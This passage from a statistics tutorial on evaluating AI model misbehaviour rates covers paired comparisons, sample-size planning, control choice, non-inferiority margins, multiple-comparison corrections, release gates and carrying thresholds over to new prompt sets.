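$$\sqrt{\frac{q - \bar{d}^{\,2}}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.18 - 0.0064}{200}} \approx 0.0295$$

where $q$ is the share of prompts on which the models differ, 36 out of 200. The 95% interval for the gain is $0.08 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0295$, or about 2.2 to 13.8 points, and it excludes zero.

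If the team had ignored the pairing and combined the two scores' separate standard errors, it would have got 4.4 points instead of 2.95, and an interval from −0.6 to 16.6. The gain would have looked compatible with no effect. The two calculations are related by

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{base}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{mod}}^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_{\text{base}}\,\text{SE}_{\text{mod}}$$

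where $r$ is the correlation between the models' results. Here $r$ is about 0.55, because the models tend to fail the same prompts. An unpaired calculation treats the mix of easy and hard prompts as a separate source of error for each model, although both models faced the same mix. Prompts that share a scenario still need the clustered version of the formula, applied to the differences.

For pass-or-fail results, Jarmak recommends *McNemar's test*, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the method had no effect, each of those 36 prompts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would occur about 1.1% of the time.

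The first method's 62 failures show no sign of an effect, but 200 prompts are too few to rule out a small one. If its results also differed from the base model's on 36 prompts, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about five points to a loss of about seven.

All of this requires a result for every prompt. The totals of 60 and 44 alone are consistent with the models differing on as few as 16 prompts or as many as 104. The interval for the gain would run from 4.2 to 11.8 points in the first case and from −1.9 to 17.9 in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot repair a faulty comparison afterwards because nobody kept detailed enough logs. A useful record contains the prompt's identifier and version, the model, the settings, the attempt number, the full response and the judge's verdict. If a team later finds a fault in its judge, it can regrade the saved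 responses without rerunning the models.

### How many prompts and repeats

Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding system on five tasks, running each task once. One configuration scored 0.054 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. When Jarmak ran every task three times, the overall difference fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the difference on that single task disappeared. Nearly all of the original difference came from one unlucky run of the lower-scoring configuration.

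To plan a test, the team has to decide on the smallest gain it wants to be able to detect, $\delta$. Miller's formula then gives the number of prompts:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_{\text{base}}^2/K_{\text{base}} + \sigma_{\text{mod}}^2/K_{\text{mod}}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, each $\sigma^2$ is a model's average inconsistency on a single prompt, and each $K$ is how many times that model answers each prompt. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size $\delta$, the first bracket is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \approx 7.85$.

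With one response per prompt, the three variances add up to the variance of $d_i$, which was 0.1736 for the second method. The table uses this variance to plan future tests. Its last column gives the number of prompts needed per model if the two models answered separate random samples from the same universe.

| Gain to detect | Prompts needed, same prompts for both models | Prompts needed per model, separate prompts |
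|---|---|---|
| 8 points | about 210 | about 470 |
| 5 points | about 550 | about 1,200 |
| 3 points | about 1,510 | about 3,330 |

Set B, with 200 prompts, is just about large enough to detect an eight-point gain but much too small to detect a three-point one. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions when the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. That figure seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the stated assumptions give an $\omega^2$ of 1/12 instead of 1/9 and therefore about 730 questions. The advice that a new evaluation should have many hundreds of questions still holds.

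Before testing a method, the team has no $d_i$ from which to estimate the variance. It can get a lower-end estimate by running the base model twice on the same prompts. The share of prompts whose results change between runs is the variance that a method with no effect would produce. A method that helps on some prompts and harms on others will add to that variance.

Suppose the result changes on 12% of prompts. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.06 for the base model and, if the modified model is equally inconsistent, $\omega^2$ is about 0.054. The next table shows the smallest gain the team could detect 80% of the time under different plans.

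| Plan | Responses per model | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one response each | 200 | 8.3 points |
| 200 prompts, ten from the base model and one from the method | 2,000 and 200 | 6.9 points |
| 200 prompts, five responses each | 1,000 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 prompts, one response each | 1,000 | 3.7 points |

For the same number of responses, new prompts help more than repeats because they reduce both kinds of variance. Repeats make sense when good prompts take a lot of work to write, as they often do. A team with many methods to test can compromise by running only the base model ten times, since it then generates the extra responses only once. Jarmak considers three runs a workable minimum, and METR runs each task six times. The team should average the repeats for each prompt before taking differences, so that repeats don't count as extra prompts.

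The value of $\delta$ should be the smallest change that would alter the decision that depends on the test, which is how Jarmak defines it. Jarmak also warns against using the observed gain afterwards. The calculation would then add nothing to the result, because a small gain would always make the test look too weak and a large one would make it look adequate.

### Choosing the control

So far the control has been the untouched base model. Comparing the modified model with it is the right way to decide whether to replace the team's current model, but may not explain why the modified model is better.

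Suppose the second method fine-tunes the model on 5,000 examples of declining a harmful request. Fine-tuning on 5,000 polite conversations about cooking might also change the misbehaviour rate, perhaps by altering the model's tone. If the model trained on cooking misbehaved on 48 of the 200 prompts (24%), only two points of the eight-point drop would come from the refusal examples. Other harmless training might weaken the model's safeguards and raise the rate to 36%. The refusal examples would then account for a 14-point drop, and a comparison with the untouched model would understate their effect. A matched control needs the same number of examples, the same training settings and texts of similar length.

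The matched control for a filter takes almost no extra work. A filter that blocked 27% of all responses at random would reduce 60 misbehaving responses to about 44, the same number as the second method. If the second method were a filter that blocked 27% of responses, it would therefore be no better than random blocking at finding misbehaviour, but comparing it with the untouched model would still show a statistically significant gain of eight points.

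Jarmak recommends similar controls for coding systems. An evaluator should run an agent with lessons from earlier tasks, with no memory, and with the raw records of those tasks to test whether remembering the lessons helps. If the raw records help as much as the lessons, then past information is useful but distilling it isn't. Jarmak also cites a study by Kapoor and colleagues in which retrying a model matched more elaborate systems on a test of short programming problems, at a fraction of the cost. Those results may not extend to large software projects, but the comparison should include a cheap alternative for the same reason it should include a matched control.

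Developers can use both types of comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safest useful answer to a risky request instead of either complying or refusing, an approach it calls safe-completions. It evaluated the approach by comparing GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and by running controlled experiments internally. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training, so only the controlled experiments can isolate its effect. These experiments require training an extra model, which is affordable for a short round of fine-tuning but may not be for a large one. A team with only the untouched control can still claim that the modified model is better, as long as it doesn't credit the improvement to a particular change.

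### Re-measuring older models

Consistent practices for evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in January 2026. Some organizations already rerun their old models when they change a test. When OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also scored GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new one. Most of the improvement on the new benchmark came between those two older models.

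In an August 2026 system card, OpenAI also warned that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The card includes fresh scores for the previous ChatGPT model, which readers can use for comparison instead.

METR (2026) published a larger re-measurement of models' *time horizons* in January. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, and moved to new testing software. It estimated new time horizons for 14 of its 33 models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, and GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If the pass mark had been 300 minutes, the same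 Opus 4.5 model would have failed the old test and passed the new one.

Most of the new estimates fell within METR's old confidence intervals, but those were wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR had changed both the tasks and the software, so it also ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. Opus 4.5's estimate fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in task scores was significant in paired tests for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, which had both done better with the old software. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes and that most came from the new tasks and random variation between runs.

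A change in the analysis can also change a score. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in the statistical model it fits to the results. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates this correction. A team that stores its results by prompt can apply such a correction to the base model and every method without rerunning them.

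METR left out the other 19 models because some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend, some needed major changes to the supporting software, and some were no longer publicly available. It had tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using the old software, before their developer withdrew them. A team that depends on someone else's base model could also lose access to it, so the team should run that model on its new prompts as soon as they are ready, even if it has no method to test yet.

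## Setting the new threshold and comparing several methods

With a new baseline of 30% on set B, the team could repeat its old procedure of putting a 95% interval around the baseline (23.6% to 36.4%) and passing any method that scores below 23.6%. Both models would then be scored on the same prompts, but the rule doesn't account for the noise in the modified model's score or the noise that the two models share.

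These two omissions work in opposite directions, and the balance depends on the correlation $r$ between the models' results. If both scores have about the same standard error, a method with no effect falls below the baseline's interval with probability

$$P\left(Z > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

The rule's error rate is 8.3% when the results are uncorrelated, 2.5% when $r$ is 0.5 and 0.1% when $r$ is 0.8. It therefore matches the stated rate only if $r$ happens to have the right value.

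Requiring a score outside the baseline's interval rejects methods that clearly work when their results are highly correlated with the baseline's. Suppose a filter fixes ten of the base model's 60 failures and causes no new ones. The failure rate falls from 30% to 25%, which is still inside the baseline's interval, so the filter is rejected. But all ten changes went the same way, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, and the 95% interval for the paired difference is 2.0 to 8.0 points.

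A better rule applies to that interval. A method passes if

$$\bar{d} - 1.96\,\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} > \delta$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the observed gain over the base model on the same prompts and $\delta$ is the gain that the team requires. With $\delta$ at zero and the standard error of 2.95 points found for the second method, a gain has to exceed 5.8 points, which means a score of 24% or lower. The team can't fix that score exactly in advance, because the standard error depends on how many prompts the two models differ on. It can fix the formula.

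### Superiority and non-inferiority

The true gain, $\Delta$, is the base model's average misbehaviour rate over the universe of prompts minus the modified model's. In a *superiority* test, the null hypothesis is that $\Delta$ is at most $\delta$ (often zero). In a *non-inferiority* test, it is that the method increases the misbehaviour rate by $\delta$ or more. In both tests, a method passes only if the data give enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis. A non-inferiority test suits a method that has some other advantage, such as lower cost, and only has to avoid making misbehaviour much worse.

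*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision-making models, defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 2.5%, which is the same as checking one end of the usual 95% interval. The table applies such rules to the team's first two methods, assuming that the first method's results also differ from the base model's on 36 prompts.

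| Claim | Lower limit must exceed | Second method (2.2 to 13.8) | First method (−6.9 to 4.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some improvement | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Improvement of more than 5 points | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| Loss of less than 5 points | −5 | Passes | Fails |

The first method's result is not significantly different from the baseline, but the team can't conclude that the method is harmless. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against reading a non-significant difference as equivalence, since it may only mean the test was too small. If a method truly had no effect and the models differed on 18% of prompts, the team would need about 1,570 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point loss.

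Researchers who compress models to save memory often claim that nothing was lost. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources with such claims and found none that had declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible". The other six cited a result they had measured, but a result can't be judged against itself.

Some recent studies declare a margin in advance. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tested whether models keep their accuracy when another model challenges their answers, and fixed a five-point margin before the runs. For the model trained with the paper's method, the interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1, which passes because even the largest loss is under five points. The base model lost between 13.5 and 28.8 points, so it fails.

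A model can also fail the test narrowly. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of three points, or about 16 of 542 programming tasks, partly because that was less than the smallest gain from moving to a larger model. The adjusted p-values for non-inferiority at three model sizes were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051, so only the middle size passes at the 5% level. The other two came so close to passing that it would be a mistake to conclude that compression harmed them but not the middle one.

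A superiority test can lead the team to adopt a useless method or abandon a good one. A non-inferiority test can lead it to accept a harmful method or reject a harmless one. With a fixed number of prompts, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. For example, if a superiority test on 200 prompts passes useless methods 2.5% of the time, it passes a method with a true gain of eight points about 77% of the time. Lowering the false pass rate to 0.5% reduces the good method's chance of passing to about 55%, while raising it to 10% increases that chance to about 92%.

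A large $\delta$ is hard to meet for the same reason. If the lower limit has to exceed five points, a method whose true gain is exactly five passes only 2.5% of the time, and it would need a true gain of about 13 points to have an 80% chance of passing. A team may only mean that the observed gain must be at least five points and the interval must exclude zero. On 200 prompts, the five-point condition then has no effect, because a gain must already exceed 5.8 points to be significant. On 1,000 prompts, a gain would only have to exceed about 2.6 points to be significant, so the five-point condition would matter.

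### Margins on different scales

A margin depends on the prompts as well, because the same requirement is mild on one set and impossible on another.

| Baseline | Cut by 10 points | Halve the rate | Halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 42.9% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 20% | 15% | 17.6% |
| 5% | Impossible | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The *odds* are the rate divided by one minus the rate, so a 40% rate has odds of 2 to 3. Halving the odds gives 1 to 3, which is a rate of 25%.

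A margin in percentage points measures how many bad responses a method avoids, regardless of how many there were to begin with. This is reasonable when each bad response does similar harm. To use the same margin on a new prompt set, a team has to assume that a method lowers the failure rate by the same number of points on both sets. With a relative margin, the team instead has to assume that a method removes the same share of failures on every set. A relative margin also depends on whether the team counts bad or good responses, because halving misbehaviour from 40% to 20% raises good behaviour by only a third, from 60% to 80%. Comparing odds avoids this asymmetry, but few people have an intuition for odds.

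Sometimes a margin that suits a method on one prompt set is wrong for another on every scale. The earlier method that worked only on pressing prompts lowered the average failure rate by 10 points on set A, 5 on set B and 20 on set C. Those cuts are 25%, 17% and 33% of the failures, and the odds of failure fall by 36%, 22% and 56%. A team that knows its prompt types can set a margin for each type. Even if a method halved the odds for both mild and pressing prompts, the odds for set A as a whole would fall by only 45%, because the odds calculated from an average rate are not the average of the odds.

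Medical researchers face the same problem in non-inferiority trials. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* describes OVIVA, a trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The researchers expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients who received antibiotics intravenously. They would accept up to 10% for tablets, which let patients leave hospital earlier, so the margin was five percentage points. If intravenous treatment had failed in only 1% of patients, the same margin would have allowed a 6% failure rate with tablets, six times as high.

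*Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* converts an absolute margin $\Delta$ at a control rate $p_c$ into a ratio of odds:

$$\Delta_{OR} = \frac{(p_c + \Delta)/(1 - p_c - \Delta)}{p_c/(1 - p_c)}$$

A five-point increase corresponds to an odds ratio of 6.3 when the control rate is 1%, 2.1 when it is 5% and 1.3 when it is 20%. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a survey of published and registered trials, found a median margin of ten points for yes-or-no outcomes. Many of these trials expected high success rates, where a ten-point margin can allow a large decline. For example, a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the failures and more than halves the odds of success.

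One remedy is to let the margin vary with the control rate. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* proposes a "non-inferiority frontier", which sets the largest acceptable rate for each possible control rate. Evaluators can more easily measure their baseline first and then choose a margin that suits that rate, whereas doctors learn the control rate only during the trial.

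A sensible margin may still be too small to test. On 200 prompts with a 5% baseline, a method that halved the rate without making any result worse would change only five results, and the team needs six for significance.

### Several methods against one baseline

Suppose the team tests five methods, all useless, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass with probability

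$$1 - 0.975^5 \approx 0.119$$

The tests aren't independent, because all five use the same baseline. If the base model happened to score badly, every method looks better. If all the models' results are equally correlated, any two comparisons with the baseline have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false pass drops to about 9%, which is still well above 2.5%.

The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each of the five methods would then have to pass at 0.5%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58. *Dunnett's procedure* is designed for comparing many treatments with one control and takes the correlation into account. It finds the value $c$ for which

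$$P\left(\max_j \frac{\bar{d}_j}{\text{SE}_j} > c\right) = 0.025$$

when none of the methods has an effect. Here $\bar{d}_j$ is the gain of method $j$. For five methods and a correlation of 0.5, $c$ is about 2.51.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) applies the procedure to AI raters, computing the distribution of the maximum from the estimated covariances. Subtracting several results from the same baseline makes the covariance between the differences positive, although the paper describes it as negative. This positive covariance is why Dunnett's multiplier is smaller than Bonferroni's.

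The second method still passes with Dunnett's multiplier, because its gain of 8.0 points exceeds the required 7.4. But it would fail if the team used the exact McNemar test with Bonferroni's correction, because its one-sided p-value of 0.57% is just above the limit of 0.5%. Both procedures are defensible, so the team has to name one beforehand.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found a similar borderline case when comparing every pair of six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was not significant under a different valid analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. In his simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false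 difference 19% of the time; the rate would have been 26% if the six tests had been independent. A team that only wants to know which methods beat the base model should skip the comparisons between methods, since each extra test makes the limit stricter.

The shared baseline also deserves more measurement than any single method, because an error in it affects every comparison. If the base model answers each prompt $K_{\text{base}}$ times and each of $k$ methods answers it $K_{\text{mod}}$ times, the within-prompt noise in a comparison is proportional to $1/K_{\text{base}} + 1/K_{\text{mod}}$ when the models are equally inconsistent. For a fixed total of $K_{\text{base}} + kK_{\text{mod}}$ responses per prompt, that noise is smallest when

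$$K_{\text{base}} = \sqrt{k}\,K_{\text{mod}}$$

For five methods, the ratio is about 2.2. With the variances used earlier to plan the test, and before any correction for comparing several methods, a second response from the base model on each of the 200 prompts would reduce the smallest detectable gain from 8.3 points to 7.5. Using those 200 responses to run all six models on 33 new prompts would reduce it to 7.7. After the second response, adding new prompts reduces it more than adding further base-model responses.

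Suppose a third method misbehaves on 50 prompts (25%) and its results differ from the base model's on 36. Its gain is five points, with an interval from −0.8 to 10.8, so it fails where the second method passed. The second method is only three points better than the third, though, and if their results also differ on 36 prompts, the interval for that difference runs from −2.9 to 8.9. The second method's pass is evidence that it beats the base model, but there is very little evidence that it beats the third method.

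A paired test also compares two particular models, so it may not show which training recipe is better. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), Schröder trained small models to predict the output of computer programs, then retrained four of them on identical data, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 16.9% compared with 16.7%. But one retrained model did better than its original on 87 questions and worse on 57, a significant difference (p = 0.0077) even though both came from the same recipe. If a method involves training, the team should train more than one model with it before concluding that the recipe is better.

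### The best of several scores

When a team tests five methods and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the method is, because luck is likely to have contributed to it.

Suppose that all five methods have a true misbehaviour rate of 30%, and that their results on the same 200 prompts have a correlation of 0.55. Excluding the noise that all five share, each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The lowest of five such rates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning method would show a rate of about 27.5%. With 20 methods, the winner would show about 26%.

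Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly resampled a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each resample, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They used resamples of $m$ tasks, fewer than the benchmark's $N$, to keep near-ties from distorting the estimate, then multiplied the average excess by $\sqrt{m/N}$ to adjust it to the full benchmark's size.

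In a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.9 points of this was luck. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation from luck ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

One test of the correction ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. On average across the benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 afterwards. The correction removes most of the inflation, but it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population.

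A team with unused prompts can avoid correcting for multiple comparisons by choosing the best method on set B, then running that method and the base model on fresh prompts from the same source. Because the second round tests only one method, the ordinary 2.5% level applies, and the team can use a looser standard in the first round. It should plan the second round for a smaller gain than it saw in the first. If luck accounts for 2.5 of the second method's eight points, the true gain is 5.5 points, and the second round needs about 450 prompts instead of 210. Luck probably accounts for less than that if the second method really is better than the other four.

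Schröder's experiments show that most of an apparent gain can disappear on fresh prompts. He had guided four series of experiments with one exam of 889 questions, selected because the base model failed them. After the first round of training in the last series, four models answered between 92 and 131 of these correctly, up from 12. On a new exam of 2,340 questions not selected for failure, the first round raised average accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, which is indistinguishable from no gain. Its apparent gain on the old exam had come largely from regression to the mean. The later rounds raised accuracy on the new exam to 13.8% and 16.7%.

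### Fixing the rule in advance

The team should choose its rule after it measures the baseline and before it scores any method. It needs the baseline because a ten-point requirement is reasonable at 30% and meaningless at 5%, and because the base model's inconsistency helps determine how many prompts to use. If the team saw a method's score before choosing the margin, that choice could decide the result. For example, the second method's interval starts at 2.2 points, so it would pass if the required gain were two points and fail if it were three.

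In the example, a method qualifies if Dunnett's lower limit for five methods is above zero on version 1 of set B, with one response per prompt and the current judge. The qualifying method with the largest gain must then beat the base model on 450 unused prompts, with the ordinary 95% interval above zero. A method that does neither has not passed, but the team will call it harmless only if its interval rules out a loss of three points.

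Teams sometimes have good reasons to change a rule, such as a broken judge or a faulty prompt. A team that revises a rule openly keeps the old rule and its verdict on record, gives the date and reason for the change, and states which results it had already seen. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, added an equivalence margin of seven points at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known. All five comparisons fell within the margin. The study labels this analysis exploratory, notes that nobody had established that a seven-point difference is negligible, and leaves its original tests unchanged.

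Schröder amended the plan for his follow-up experiments once, before he had any of their verdicts. In one of them, accuracy on the new exam doubled over three rounds, but his rule required a gain in every round, so he reported that the experiment had not met its criterion. Readers can judge both the doubled accuracy and the missed criterion, which would have been harder if he had quietly dropped the first round from the rule.

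### Release gates

A *release gate* is an automatic rule for deciding whether a new version of a system may ship. Two preprints from October 2026 study how often such gates give the wrong result.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate for systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. It first treats every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, separately for general, specialized and critical questions. In the stricter of two settings, it ships the new version if that probability is below 40%, blocks it at 80% or above, and otherwise refers it to a person.

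They compared this Bayesian gate with a naive gate that lets the new version ship if its observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old version's. In their simulation, the old version passed 90%, 85% and 80% of the three kinds of question. The new version was five points worse, the same or five points better on each kind. They ran each case 1,000 times at each test size, from 20 to 200 questions. The table shows how often each gate let the new version ship with 200 questions. The last row gives the calculated rate for a non-inferiority test under the same conditions, with the same three-point margin and a 2.5% significance level.

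| Gate | 5 points worse | No change | 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 29.3% | 82.1% | 99.8% |
| Bayesian, stricter setting | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| Non-inferiority test | about 1% | about 14% | about 73% |

Across all test sizes, the naive gate shipped 29.3% to 41.8% of the worse versions, and the stricter Bayesian gate shipped 22.2% to 35.1%. The improvement comes from the stricter limit. With the more lenient limit, which refers a version to a person only when the probability reaches 50%, the Bayesian gate shipped 29.8% to 43.9%, no better than the naive gate.

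The non-inferiority test approves a version only if the data rule out a loss of three points or more, while the other two gates approve it unless there are signs of harm. The non-inferiority test therefore approves far fewer harmful versions, but it also holds back most harmless ones because 200 questions are too few to rule out a loss of that size. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a bad release would do and how much time people have for reviews.

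Zeloni and colleagues also simulated the two versions' results as independent, although in practice both versions answer the same questions. If the results had a correlation of 0.55, the naive gate would ship only about 21% of the worse versions on 200 questions. Pairing would also change the Bayesian gate's results, and they list a paired Bayesian gate as future work.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies gates made of many tests. Its results are calculated from a mathematical model, without simulated or real systems. In the main example, there are 100 bad candidates for every good one. A bad candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time. The aim is for 99% of the candidates that pass every test to be good.

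The answer depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. In the model, each candidate's underlying result on a test is

$$S = \sqrt{\rho}\,\theta + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is common to all the tests, $\varepsilon$ is specific to one test and $\rho$ is the correlation between tests. For a bad candidate, a high $\theta$ means that its flaw is hard for any of the tests to detect.

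| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

When the tests are independent, allowing a few failures keeps more good candidates. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 then meets the target and keeps nearly all of them. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes misses the target, because only 86% of the candidates that pass are good. Prompt sets written by the same people and scored by the same judge will probably share blind spots, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than the number of sets suggests.

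The share of good candidates also matters when using a single threshold. If one in ten of the team's methods truly gains eight points and the rest do nothing, a test that passes 77% of the good methods and 2.5% of the others will produce a set of passes in which nearly a quarter are useless. The numbers in Pollanen's table depend on his assumptions, and few teams know how their tests' errors correlate.

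Neither preprint deals with prompts that change between versions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) does, and reports on four weeks of testing a marketing assistant against fixed percentage thresholds. A version had to complete at least 80% of tasks, keep the context in 90% of research conversations, pass 95% of safety tests, cite evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it, and respond quickly enough. The gate approved 36 of 38 runs and rejected the other two because only half of the answers that needed evidence cited it.

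During those weeks, the main question bank grew from 59 questions to 133, and the thresholds stayed the same. Task success averaged 99.8% over the runs with 59 questions and 96.5% over the runs with 106. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions but acknowledges that only tests on a fixed set could confirm this. Running an early version on the larger bank would have helped show whether the questions had become harder or the system had become worse. The lower scores still passed the gate because its 80% threshold was 12 to 15 points below the system's normal performance, so a version that had become ten points worse would also have passed.

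The safety results follow the question bank even more closely. Every run on the 59-question bank scored 97%, every run on the 88-question bank 98%, and every run on the 106-question bank 96%. The assistant changed many times over those runs, but its reported safety score changed only when the question bank changed. The switch to 106 questions left the score one point above the pass mark.

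## Carrying an old threshold over to new prompts

Comparing a method with a fresh baseline shows whether the method improves on the base model. But sometimes the old threshold has to represent the same standard on the new prompts. A company may have promised a customer a certain standard of behaviour, or a team may want to compare this year's models with those it tested three years ago.

Suppose the team in the example also releases a model only if it misbehaves on at most 25% of the prompts in set A. Most of those prompts have since leaked into training data, so the team needs an equivalent threshold for set B.

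### The requirement and its number

Someone chose the 25% threshold to express a requirement about behaviour. When the prompts change, the number can change while the requirement stays the same.

Safety frameworks have sometimes defined an ability by the test used to measure it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which set out the safeguards that more dangerous models would need, defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Under that definition, a model that scored 49% did not have the ability, even if better testing would have revealed it. For this reason, one reader asked Anthropic to separate the ability from its measurement.

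Anthropic's evaluation report of May 2024 treated success on half of the tasks as a "yellow line", or warning mark. A critic replied that, under the policy's literal wording, this was the dangerous level itself. The critic accepted that the old threshold might be too low, but wanted Anthropic to raise it through a formal amendment.

A later version of the policy relied less on numbers. Staff wrote a report arguing that a model was sufficiently below a capability threshold, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approved or rejected it. This let the evidence change along with the tests but left more to judgement. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, models had reached the top of the scale on most of the autonomy tests, and Anthropic based its argument partly on a survey of its employees.

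### Pass marks set by judgement

Professional examiners work out the pass mark from the requirement, using a *standard-setting study*. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The average of their estimates becomes the pass mark. In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort real candidates into competent and not yet competent, and the examiners set the pass mark where the two groups' score distributions cross.

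The team could use the Angoff method on misbehaviour. Suppose its reviewers decide that a barely acceptable model would misbehave on 10% of mild prompts and 40% of pressing ones. Half of set A's prompts are mild, so the threshold there is 25%. Three quarters of set B's prompts are mild, so the same judgement gives

$$0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.175$$

or 17.5%. But if the reviewers had settled on 20% for mild prompts and 30% for pressing ones, the threshold would also have been 25% on set A, and 22.5% on set B. A team that recorded only the 25% can't tell which of these it meant.

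The method's weakness is that it depends on what the experts imagine. Teachers have seen many students who were only just competent, but few people have comparable experience of barely acceptable models. Examiners usually set the pass mark once, then use results from real candidates to find the equivalent mark on later versions of the exam, instead of repeating the whole study each time.

### Linking through the base model

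Psychologists call this adjustment *equating* when the two versions have the same content and differ only in difficulty. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes a design in which the same people take both versions. If they average 72 on the first and 77 on the second, the second is five points easier. Examiners have to vary the order of the versions, because people get tired or improve with practice, and find people willing to take both. Evaluators have neither problem with a language model that starts each conversation afresh.

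The simplest conversion, *mean equating*, assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same at every score:

$$x_B = x_A - \bar{x}_A + \bar{x}_B$$

Here $x_A$ is a score on set A, $x_B$ is its equivalent on set B, and the bars mark the shared models' average scores. The team has one shared model, the base model, which scored 40% on set A and 30% on set B. The 25% threshold therefore becomes 25 − 40 + 30 = 15%.

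Subtraction works badly near the ends of the scale. A threshold of 8% on set A would become −2% on set B, which no model could meet. The *Rasch model*, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, avoids this by working with log-odds. It gives the probability that a model behaves acceptably on a prompt as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, here its ability to resist misbehaving, and $\beta$ is the prompt's difficulty. The log-odds of good behaviour, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, are simply $\theta - \beta$. A change in difficulty therefore shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, and the resulting rate always stays between 0% and 100%.

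As a first approximation, the team can treat each prompt set as one large prompt. The base model behaves well 60% of the time on set A and 70% of the time on set B. Its log-odds of behaving well are therefore 0.405 on A and 0.847 on B, which makes set B easier by 0.442. On set A, the threshold of 25% misbehaviour corresponds to log-odds of 1.099. Adding 0.442 gives 1.540 on set B, or a misbehaviour rate of about 17.6%. On both sets, a model at the threshold has half the base model's odds of misbehaving.

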